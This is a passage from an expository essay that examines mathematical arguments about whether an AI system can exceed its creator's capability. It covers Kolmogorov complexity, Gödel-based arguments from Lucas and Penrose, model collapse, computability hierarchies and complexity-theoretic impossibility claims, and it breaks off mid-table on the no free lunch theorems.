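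Another of their experiments bears more directly on creators. A program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and hid part of the table from the models. To predict the next symbol, a model had to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far. The models learned to do this, although the program that generated the data never made such estimates. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, following a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the culprit's name, a reader has to work it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the culprit first and then invented the clues. A model that learns to predict what people write may therefore need skills that the writers did not use.

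Epiplexity does not measure capability, however. Finzi and colleagues warn that a model can learn a lot of structure that is useless for a given task. They prove that data with high epiplexity exist, but the proof guarantees only a very modest amount of epiplexity. They conjecture, but do not prove, that there is no limit to how far the best model can exceed the program that generated its data. Most of their evidence comes from experiments with small models.

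*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) says that an earlier measure of this kind lets computation create information "in violation of the classical data processing inequality". This is a little misleading, because the inequality still holds for mutual information. The newer measures instead describe how much information an observer can extract in the time available. Suppose a spy intercepts an encrypted message and has the published key that the sender used to encrypt it. The encrypted message and the key together determine the original message, so in Shannon's sense the spy has nothing left to learn, but he still can't decrypt it in the time he has.

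### Why a very general predictor must be complex

A defender of the ceiling might reply that chess is a single skill, and that an agent capable of many different things would have to be complex. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proves a result of this kind for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

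For any predictor p, the proof constructs a sequence that p gets wrong at every digit. Each digit is the opposite of the one p predicts from the digits before it. The program that generates this sequence consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence of about its own complexity, and a predictor that can learn all sequences up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

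Together with the bound on the output of a program, this limits what an agent can learn. Suppose that the creator is a program of complexity n that takes no input and uses no randomness. An agent that it outputs can't have a complexity much above n, so it can't learn every sequence up to complexity 2n, for example. But real creators take in a great deal of input. The limit also depends on the creator's complexity, and a complex creator may be a very poor predictor, so the theorem allows an agent to be far better than its creator.

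The word "every" also matters, because a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0, for example, learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of 0s, even if a billion random digits come first. Legg's theorem concerns only the hardest sequences at each level of complexity, and he shows that these are extraordinarily slow to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps. For the hundredth digit, this limit would allow a computer that performs a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. Only sequences that keep exceeding such limits require a complex predictor, and nobody will ever encounter one, because natural processes don't take trillions of years to produce outcomes such as tomorrow's weather.

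Prediction is still hard in practice, because Legg's short predictor is hopelessly slow. His theorem also has versions for measures of complexity that take time into account, so even a fast predictor fails on some fairly simple sequences. This is true of every predictor, including the agent's creator, and Legg's proof shows how to build an agent that outperforms her. If she predicts by a fixed procedure, she will be wrong at every step on the sequence built to contradict her. An agent that runs her procedure and then gives the opposite answer will be right at every step. It is only a few instructions longer than her procedure and barely slower, though it is useful only for this task.

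### Complexity that nobody can prove

Legg then derives a limit on proof, modeled on an incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Chaitin showed that for every consistent formal system there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L.

Suppose a formal system could prove that some string has a complexity above L. One could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds such a proof, and prints the string. This program contains only the axioms, the search instructions and the number L, so if L is large, the program is much shorter than L bits. It would therefore print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. Finzi and colleagues report that L is often no more than a few thousand.

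Chaitin liked to say that nobody can derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. This limits only what people can prove about complex objects. Anyone can make such an object by tossing a coin a million times and recording the results. The chance that the record has a complexity of 999,980 bits or less is below one in a million, so the person who tossed the coin has almost certainly made something far more complex than L, though her formal system can't prove it.

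Legg proves a similar corollary: for n above some threshold, a formal system that proves only true statements can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. He estimates that the threshold is around n = 1,000. He concludes that researchers can't discover very powerful predictors through mathematics, and that at some point they must develop them mainly by experiment.

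This doesn't mean that nobody can write such a predictor. Legg describes one that would work for any given n if it contained the number of programs up to length n that produce digits forever. There is no general way to calculate this number, but it is less than 2^(n+1), so someone who wrote a version of the predictor for each possible value would have written one that works, without knowing which. This is like the case of the woman and the safe, except that for n = 1,000 this would take more programs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

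### Von Neumann's threshold

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann considered the same problem for machines that build other machines, years before anyone had defined Kolmogorov complexity. He began with the intuition behind the ceiling. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it as well as the equipment to build it, so each generation should be simpler than the one before. But living things reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods evolution has made some of them much more complex.

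His answer was a design with four parts: a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes the other three. The constructor can build whatever a tape describes, so it follows this one to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then runs the copier to duplicate the tape and puts the duplicate into the new machine, which is now a complete copy of its parent. Because the machine uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another description, and so on forever.

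If someone adds the description of another device to the tape, the machine builds that device too, and its descendants inherit it. Random changes to this part of the tape also pass to the offspring, and some will describe a more elaborate device. Von Neumann concluded that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can build machines more complex than themselves, while those below it can build only simpler ones.

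His design for self-copying is exact, but his threshold is less so, because he had no precise measure of complexity. In his account, the extra complexity comes from the random changes or from whoever edits the tape, and by Kolmogorov's measure it does need a source. But a constructor could do without either by building the machine described by tape number 1, then tape number 2, and so on through every possible tape. Eventually it would build machines far more complex than itself. The bound still holds, because singling out one of these machines requires its number on the list, and a long number is itself complex. The obstacle is again time, since the constructor might have to count to about 2^1,000 to reach a machine 1,000 bits more complex than itself.

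### The cost of a good search

A creator cannot feasibly check every possible machine, and most random changes do harm, so it needs some way to find the few good designs among the many bad ones. William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks have tried to measure how much information this takes. Their paper *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009) argues that no search does better on average than random guessing unless it uses information about the particular problem.

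Dembski and Marks measure active information by comparing probabilities. A random guess at a three-digit code succeeds once in a thousand times, so the problem is worth about 10 bits. Someone who knows the last digit succeeds once in a hundred times, which leaves 6.6 bits. The active information is the difference, 3.3 bits. In an early critique, *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, Erik (2007) points out that Dembski's older measures of information are also logarithms of probabilities. They describe how far a result beats chance. The definition of active information doesn't support treating information as a substance that a creator can run out of.

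*The Conservation of Information* (Dembski, 2006) asks whether finding a good search is any easier than solving the original problem. The answer bears on whether an agent can be more capable than its creator, because a creator who looks for a good agent is searching for a searcher. *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) argues that the higher-level search is no easier. In the simplest version of the argument, suppose that a collection of methods opens the safe once in a thousand tries on average. At most one method in ten can then succeed once in a hundred tries or more, or the average would be higher. A blind pick therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of finding such a method. Finding one takes at least 3.3 bits of information, which is also the advantage gained by raising the success rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred.

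The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the creator picks blindly. If she can test methods on the safe and keep the ones that work, she gets information from the safe, as Ashby's tester got it from the world. The claim about averages also covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern. It is related to the "no free lunch" theorems, and it does not show how well a search does on the problems people actually have.

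Most of the published criticism, including Felsenstein and English's *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015), concerns evolution, because Dembski and Marks's work is part of a case for a designer. One reply is that ordinary physics can supply the information. If, as Ashby argued, small changes usually have small effects, a search that moves in small steps beats random guessing without anyone having arranged it.

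Intelligent Design the Future's *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026) summarises Dembski's current view as the claim that a search redistributes information from existing sources. Those sources don't have to be the creator, so the principle would not limit an agent to its creator's capability even if one accepted all of it.

### Models trained on their own output

All of these arguments are stronger when an agent can learn only from itself. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied this case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.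 Researchers call this degradation model collapse. Rare things tend to disappear first, because a finite sample of a model's output may leave them out, and the next model is then trained without them.

Zenil and colleagues calculate this loss exactly for a very simple case, which can be pictured as a bag of marbles in several colours. Someone draws a marble, notes its colour and puts it back, 100 times, then fills a new bag in exactly the proportions noted and repeats the process. The diversity of a bag is the chance that two random draws differ in colour. With N draws per round, diversity falls on average by a fraction 1/N each round, or 1 percent here. About 37 percent of it remains after 100 rounds, and less than 1 percent after 500. If the process continues for long enough, only one colour, determined by chance, will be left.

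These results depend on each generation's output replacing the earlier data. Shumailov and colleagues found much milder degradation when they kept a tenth of the original data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), kept all the original data and added each generation's output to it. They proved for a simple statistical model that errors grow without limit if new data replace the old, but stay below a fixed bound if the data accumulate. They found the same contrast in experiments with language and image models.

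Zenil and colleagues add that the original error can still disappear when the share of real data shrinks towards zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity. In their model, each generation is a blend of the previous generation and the true distribution. If the true distribution's share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the error eventually disappears. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and half of the error remains for ever. When each generation is also a finite sample, the samples must grow fast enough for the corrections to outweigh the noise.

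Their main argument doesn't depend on sampling errors at all. Suppose that a model with output distribution Q trains a successor R to imitate it, with unlimited samples. The successor's average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

H(Q) is the randomness in the model's own output, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. This theorem sets a ceiling on the successor, but it assumes that imitation is the only goal of training.

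*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a broader conclusion. It treats model collapse as a loss of information that would affect even a model with perfect knowledge of itself, and it claims an "empirical consensus" that current self-improvement consistently levels off. But the studies it cites for this claim date from 2023 and 2024 and concern models that revise their own answers. They are weak evidence about current systems, and even weaker evidence about a system that can check its work against something outside itself.

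Zenil and colleagues are more cautious than their paper's title suggests. Their argument applies to a closed loop, in which the training targets, the evidence and the judgement of success all come from the same model. They don't count self-play as closed, because the rules of the game determine who won. The same holds for machine-checked proofs and for code whose speed engineers can measure. In all these cases, the model may generate all its own training data and still improve.

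Even a training loop with no outside information can raise capability if it does something other than imitate. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over twelve wrong ones. Someone who samples 100 answers and takes the most common will almost certainly get the right one. If she trains a successor to give that answer straight away, its score on the question rises from 40 percent to nearly 100. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the right answer was already the model's most common one. If the most common answer is wrong, the same procedure trains the successor to give that wrong answer, and repeating the procedure won't correct it.

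Zenil and colleagues see this as the difficulty for an intelligence explosion. The way chess games are scored stays the same however strong the players become, but a system meant to improve at everything would also have to improve the tests it uses to judge itself. The more of those tests it writes, the harder it is to tell whether it is becoming more competent or only agreeing with itself more.

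## Arguments from Gödel's theorem and from the limits of computation

The arguments from information limit what an agent can get from its creator. Another group of arguments starts from something that no machine can do, whoever builds it. If people can do it, no machine can match them, let alone surpass them. One version relies on Gödel's theorem and another on the halting problem.

### Lucas and Penrose

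The best-known version comes from the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. Lucas's argument goes as follows.

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has only finitely many kinds of operation and built-in assumptions.
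2. Someone with enough paper could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules. Every truth of arithmetic that the machine can produce is then a theorem of a formal system.
3. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G, which amounts to "this system does not prove G".
4. The machine can't produce G.
5. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the system doesn't prove G, and therefore that G is true.
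6. For every consistent machine, then, there is a truth that a person can see and the machine can't produce, so no machine can do everything a mind can do.

An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but the new machine would have a Gödel sentence of its own. She could add a rule that produces one Gödel sentence after another forever, but the rule is finite, so the enlarged machine still has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to name a particular machine and Lucas then points to something it can't do.

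This is an argument for a ceiling only if we also assume that an agent isn't more capable than its creator when it fails at even one thing its creator can do. Lucas didn't assume that. He thought that machines could produce truths of arithmetic far better than people in many respects, and he called the question they can't answer "niggling". He aimed to show that minds and machines differ, and he left open which is superior. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes a 1990 paper in which he denied claiming that the mind is uniformly better.

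Lucas even allowed that people might one day build something that answers the Gödel question correctly. Turing had suggested that machines might change character above a certain complexity, as a nuclear pile does above its critical size. Lucas replied that if this happened, the builders would have created a mind and not a machine, in the same sense as parents do. Whether the result is called a mind or a machine makes no difference to the ceiling claim, because the builders would have made it either way.

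### Knowing that a machine is consistent

Step 5 is the weak point in the argument. Gödel's reasoning proves only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent.

For some machines, seeing that the Gödel sentence is true would require solving a famous open problem. Suppose a machine proves whatever follows from Peano arithmetic together with one extra axiom, Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. If the conjecture is false, some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Peano arithmetic can prove this by checking all the smaller primes, so the system is inconsistent. The system's Gödel sentence is true exactly if the system is consistent, and therefore exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Anyone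 who could see that this Gödel sentence is true would have settled the conjecture, which is still open.

Lucas agreed that his argument requires the machine to be consistent and that this can't be proved absolutely. He answered that people can establish consistency by informal arguments, and that they have to assume their own consistency if thought is to be possible at all. Informal arguments do work in some cases, such as Peano arithmetic, which mathematicians are confident is consistent because its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers. But step 6 covers every consistent machine, and informal arguments don't work for the machine with Goldbach's conjecture. Having to assume something is also not evidence that it is true. Lucas himself mentions that the natural, informal theory of sets turned out to be contradictory.

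Lucas later conceded, in *Satan stultified* (2003), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's point that the argument can't be purely mathematical and needs philosophical premises. In *This Gödel is killing me* (2003), he answered "Maybe not" to the question of whether people are entitled to assert their own consistency, though he rejected his critic's reasons for doubting it. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Lucas Against Mechanism II*, likewise describes the challenge to each machine as resting on "certain credible premises" about Lucas himself. According to *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (2020), Gödel's theorems imply instead that we can't prove that we are consistent.

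The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that people withdraw their contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also considered a machine that rejects the longer proof whenever it has proved both a statement and its negation. He dismissed this rule as arbitrary and nothing like the way a mind works.

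He is probably right about people, but engineers can also build machines that make mistakes and correct them. Lucas held that Gödel's theorem would still apply to such a machine. If so, to see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, a person must first know that its corrections will remove every error. That is harder to know than whether a fixed list of axioms is consistent.

### Whiteley's sentence

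The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in a paper with the same title, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). He doubted that a "logical conjuring-trick" could settle whether minds are machines, though he didn't want to defend the view that they are. His reply is best known for the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence".

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", then either the sentence is false, and he has said something false, or it is true, and he is inconsistent. A consistent and truthful Lucas therefore can't assert it, which is what makes it true. Other people can assert it without difficulty, but nobody would conclude from this that they are better philosophers than Lucas.

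Whiteley's sentence is less exact than Gödel's. G is a statement about whole numbers, while "consistently assert" has no precise meaning. Self-referential sentences in ordinary language can also lead to paradox, so a defender of Lucas could reasonably refuse to treat the two sentences alike. But Whiteley's point also holds for formal systems.

Standard set theory is strong enough to prove nearly all of published mathematics. Let G be its Gödel sentence, and let a second system have G as its only axiom. If set theory is consistent, the second system proves a truth that set theory can't, but it proves hardly anything else. On an exam consisting of G and a thousand well-known theorems, set theory would score 1,000 and the second system would score 1. So G shows that set theory isn't at least as good as the second system on every question, but it doesn't establish which is more capable overall.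 Turing made a similar point when he used the phrase "petty triumph" for finding a question that a single machine can't answer correctly.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, by the computer scientists Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan, contains an argument that is related to Lucas's but more careful, because it doesn't claim that people can do something no machine can. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that either answers a problem or outputs "don't know", and they define three properties it might have.

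- The system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trust the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. They may have a proof or only test results, and they may be mistaken.
- The system is a human-level reasoner if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. Their second definition fills the gap in Lucas's argument. Lucas had to claim that people can see that a machine is consistent, but Panigrahy and Sharan need only consider people who already assume the system never makes a false claim.

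In the main example, a system A receives the text of a program and has to determine whether the program stops on every input. The next step is to construct a program, called the Gödel program, that takes as input the text of a program P and a step-by-step record of a run of A. It works in two stages.

1. It checks whether the record shows a valid run of A on P that ends with the verdict that P always stops. If not, the Gödel program stops immediately.
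2. If the record passes, the Gödel program runs P on the same two inputs and outputs something different from P's output.

If A is accurate, the Gödel program always stops, because checking a finite record takes finite time and the program runs P only when A has correctly found that P always stops.

But A can't give this verdict on the Gödel program itself. If it did, someone could feed the Gödel program its own text and the record of that run. The record would pass the check, so the program would run itself on the same inputs and output something different from its own output. No program that stops can do this, so an accurate A has to output "don't know". Anyone who trusts A can use the reasoning in the previous paragraph to conclude that the Gödel program always stops.

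Results about halting often no longer apply once there is a time limit, but Panigrahy and Sharan give a version that does. They construct a program that runs a system A to determine whether the program itself will stop within T steps. The program stops if A outputs no, and otherwise loops forever. If A is accurate, the program does not stop within T steps, but A can't output that answer unless it runs for nearly T steps itself. If T is 10^20, this would take a computer that performs a billion steps a second more than 3,000 years. A person who trusts A to be accurate can work out the answer from this argument in a few minutes.

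They also relax the demand for perfect accuracy by letting A give a verdict with some probability, as long as that probability is within 0.25 of the actual chance that the program stops. There is still a program that stops with a probability of at least 0.99 on which A must always output "don't know".

### What "always" requires

These limits are real, but whether they amount to a ceiling depends on the third definition. The abstract describes human-level reasoning as "always matching or exceeding human capability", so a single missed problem disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that retraining A to handle its Gödel program would produce a new system with a new Gödel program. This is true, but the new system would still fail only on problems that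 someone constructs to defeat it.

A program that reports a theorem only when it has a machine-checked proof in Lean comes close to being both accurate and trusted. Its users believe that Lean's rules never lead to a contradiction, and if they are right, the program can't report the consistency of those rules as a theorem. It could still prove theorems that none of its users could have found.

The users' advantage doesn't depend on being human, because a second program that has "A is accurate" as an axiom could also derive that A's Gödel program always stops. If A adopted the same axiom about itself and gave that verdict, the Gödel program would run forever when given its own text and the record, so the verdict would be false. The second program can give the verdict without making it false because the Gödel program contains A and not the second program.

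The definitions have a strange result when applied to a person. Suppose that Maria answers yes-or-no questions, says "pass" when she isn't sure, and never makes a mistake. Her colleagues know this and trust her. One of them asks, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" If she says no, the correct answer is yes, and if she says yes, the correct answer is no, so she has to pass. Her colleagues can work out that she will pass, which makes the correct answer no. They have provably solved a problem that Maria can't solve, so by these definitions she isn't a human-level reasoner.

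Maria's question is a simplified example, but the original construction also applies to her if some program could reproduce her reasoning. A defender can't simply assume that no program could, because that is what Lucas was trying to prove. The theorem doesn't apply to real people because they make mistakes, but it doesn't apply to machines that make mistakes either. Panigrahy and Sharan note that human reasoning is error-prone and say they are not arguing that it is strictly superior. If the creator is computable, accurate and trusted, she fails the test too, so the theorem gives no reason to rank her above the agent she builds.

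### A ceiling measured by computability

The halting problem does put a ceiling on what a creator can make, if we measure capability by which problems an agent can solve in full, with no limit on time. Suppose the creator is a program that gets no outside help and writes another program that solves the halting problem. Running the first program and then the second would be a mechanical procedure for solving the halting problem, and Turing proved that none exists. A computable creator can therefore produce a device that solves the halting problem only if something uncomputable comes from outside.

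Tossing coins doesn't help a program solve the halting problem. Suppose a program used random tosses and gave the right answer to each halting question with a probability of at least two thirds. An ordinary program could then work through the possible sequences of tosses, add up the probability of each answer, and output the first answer to pass one half.

Logicians have extended this idea to a hierarchy. A program connected to a box that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs can solve the original halting problem. It cannot solve the halting problem for programs connected to the box, because Turing's proof applies to them too. A stronger box would solve that problem but leave a harder one, and this continues without end. The hierarchy gives a result with exactly the form of a ceiling theorem. If cap(X) is the level that X has reached in the hierarchy, then cap(A)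 ≤ cap(C) for every agent A that a creator C can produce from its own resources.

Nobody knows how to build even the first box. An imaginary machine that could complete infinitely many steps would serve as that box, because it could run any program and determine whether it ever stopped.

### Bringsjord's argument against the singularity

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, used this hierarchy to argue against the singularity, another name for Good's intelligence explosion. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that human-level AI would lead to AI somewhat above the human level, and then to AI as far above people as people are above mice. Chalmers summarises two objections from Bringsjord in *The Singularity*. The main one is that systems at the level of Turing machines can never create systems above that level, so ordinary AI can't lead to the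 last stage. The other is that human minds are above that level and AI is not, so AI can't even reach the human level.

The main objection relies on a correct theorem, but it assumes that an agent far more intelligent than people would have to be at a higher level of the hierarchy. Chalmers replies that intelligence varies enormously within a single level. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be at the level of Turing machines, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of it.

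The other objection depends on the premise that human minds can do something uncomputable. Chalmers says that Bringsjord has defended this premise elsewhere with arguments from Gödel's theorem, so it faces the same difficulties as Lucas's argument. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of the case against Bringsjord's side in a proposed debate book, contrasts such arguments with the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable. Mathematicians generally accept that proof, but no argument that some part of thinking is uncomputable is as widely accepted.

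Human performance doesn't support the premise either. Anyone who could solve the halting problem could settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open. Bringsjord could reply that minds go beyond Turing machines in some more limited way, but he would then have to specify a problem that minds can solve and Turing machines can't.

Even if human minds do something uncomputable, that doesn't establish a ceiling on the machines people can build. If those minds are part of nature, nature must contain uncomputable processes, and Chalmers sees no obvious reason why engineers couldn't use them in a machine. The hierarchy theorem would allow this, because it prevents creators only from building things above their own level. Bringsjord needs the further premise that people's means of building AI are limited to the level of Turing machines, and he doesn't argue for it. Chalmers adds that an AI system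 at the Turing-machine level might itself observe and manipulate uncomputable processes, and so assemble a machine above its own level. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only what a system can create using its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs.

Levels of computability also differ only over infinite sets of questions. For any twenty programs, there are 1,048,576 possible lists of answers to whether each one stops, and one of those lists is right. A very simple program that prints the right list would answer every question correctly. For any finite exam, then, some ordinary program can pass, however hard the questions are. A defender can fairly reply that someone has to find the right list, and that a mind with access to uncomputable truths would find it much more easily. That would be a practical advantage, but the evidence for it would have to come from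 people's actual results on such questions.

If the creator and the agent are both computable, the hierarchy puts them on the same level, and cap(A) ≤ cap(C) holds because the two sides are equal. Samuel was on the same level as the checkers program that beat him, unless his mind did something uncomputable. To rank two computable agents, we have to compare how much they can do with limited time and computation, and the hierarchy ignores those limits.

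## The claim that human-level ability cannot be learned or computed

Complexity theory studies how quickly the time and computation needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input. A problem is tractable if some program always solves it in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n². It is intractable if every program needs far more steps than that on some inputs, such as 2ⁿ. When n is 100, n² is only 10,000, but 2ⁿ is more than a million trillion trillion.

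In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues use this theory to argue that nobody can build a human-like mind by training a program on data. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, who claimed that minds do something no machine can do, they assume that human thinking is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. They argue that finding it would take an astronomical amount of time.

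### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data. Each item pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both coded as 0s and 1s. The pairs come from a distribution D, which gives the probability of every pair. Dr Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, but the finished program must fit in a fixed amount of memory.

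The standard for success is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s the ones that people might display in situation s. A behaviour picked at random from B is human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|, and Dr Ingenia's program A only has to do slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the length of the description of a situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might display any of ten of them. A random choice would then be human-like 1 percent of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², the trained program needs to be human-like only 1.01 percent of the time. The training can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

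### The proof

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of n digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true:

- a fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly;
- no program of at most k bits does better than a coin toss, except by a negligible margin.

The task is to determine which. This can be hard. If the labels come from a cipher with a secret key, for example, a short program that contains the key predicts every label, yet the labels look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable. Like most results of this kind, his proof assumes that some problems are slow to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this (its usual form is P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved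 it.

If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the method on them with a memory limit of k bits.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh strings.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

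The method will almost certainly find a program that beats a coin toss if a perfect program exists, but it can't find one if no program of that size beats a coin toss. The procedure would therefore quickly solve a problem that Hirahara proved intractable, so no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will always reveal how different they are from people.

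### Whose behaviour?

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies the mistake in the proof. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means human-level or human-like ability.) Dr Ingenia needs a method that can learn human behaviour, but the procedure runs that method on labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on ciphers. The appendix to the proof requires the method to work for any distribution, which makes the theorem valid but turns it into a theorem about learning anything at all. It shows that some patterns are too hard to learn even though a fast program could produce them, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

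Nothing in the proof describes human behaviour, so, as Guerzhoy points out, one could replace human behaviour with the task of classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of labelled images. The proof would then show that no program can learn this task, but neural networks have learned it. It would also show that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which only requires comparing an image's average brightness with a threshold.

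Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem. This is easy to check for at least one kind of behaviour. Suppose the situation is an unfinished piece of English prose and the behaviour is the next word. If there are 50,000 words to choose from and people might plausibly write any of 100, chance is 0.2 percent. About one word in twenty in English prose is "the", so a program that always writes "the" does about 25 times better than chance, however long the text is. This program isn't intelligent, so meeting the standard is no evidence of human-level ability. But the program's success means that ordinary prose isn't one of the hard distributions in the theorem.

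According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has replied that the distribution isn't completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to sample from it, and has suggested that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy answers that it excludes very little, because a fast program can also produce gibberish that no person would write.

Guerzhoy also considers a better defence, which is that people can follow almost any procedure, including the steps of a cipher, so perhaps some human behaviour is as hard to learn as anything else. He replies that people do long calculations with pen and paper, and that a learner who sees the intermediate steps may have a much easier task. If the data leave out the steps and the secret key, learning may be impossible, but the reason is uninteresting, since a second person couldn't predict the encrypted messages without the key either, and nobody would say that she lacked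 human-level ability.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. Repairing the impossibility proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. The repaired proof would also have to take into account that every learning method favours some patterns over others, and that one method's bias might suit human behaviour.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use language. If no physical process could do this tractably, then either P = NP or something extremely unlikely happened here. This doesn't refute the theorem, because evolution didn't work by imitating samples of human behaviour. But it counts against a broader claim that van Rooij and colleagues make near the end of their paper, that there is no way to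 automate the creation of minds, since evolution created them, though it took billions of years.

Even a repaired proof wouldn't put an upper limit on capability, because under the theorem, a system succeeds only if it does what people do. If human players would choose one of three moves in a chess position and AlphaZero finds a better fourth move, that move counts as a failure, just as a random move outside those three would.

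### Hard cases and ordinary cases

Suppose a host wants to seat 100 guests at three large tables so that no two enemies share a table. There are 3^100 arrangements, or about 5 × 10^47. If some method could solve this problem quickly for every list of guests and enemies, P would equal NP, so probably no such method exists.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of guests are enemies. The host can show that no arrangement works by finding four guests who are all enemies of one another, since two of them would have to share a table. Four guests form six pairs, so any given four are all enemies with a probability of 1 in 64. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four guests, which gives about 61,000 such groups on average. A computer would find one almost immediately.

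This method easily solves the problem for nearly every random list, but it fails on lists that contain no such group. Some of those lists still allow no arrangement, and proving this can be extremely hard, so the problem is hard in the worst case.

Structure can also make a problem easy. With only two tables, the host can seat one guest, put all her enemies at the other table, put their enemies at the first, and so on. If the remaining guests have no link to those already seated, the host starts again with one of them. The process ends when everyone has a seat or two enemies end up together, and it is quick for every possible list of enemies. Guerzhoy gives a similar example from logic, where a problem that is hard in general becomes easy if each condition involves only two statements. To apply a worst-case theorem to human behaviour, one would have to show that human behaviour is one of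 the hard cases.

### No free lunch

The no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, concern average performance, not the worst case. They imply that every learner does equally well, on average over all possible functions, on inputs it hasn't seen. This may seem to rule out a learner that is good at everything.

Suppose a learner observes whether an egg is soft or hard after boiling for 5 and 10 minutes, and has to predict whether it will be soft or hard after 15. Eight functions map the three times to the two outcomes. One learner predicts that the result at 15 minutes will match the result at 10, and another predicts the opposite.

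| 5 min | 10 min | 15 min | Predicts the same | Predicts the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | soft | soft | right | wrong |
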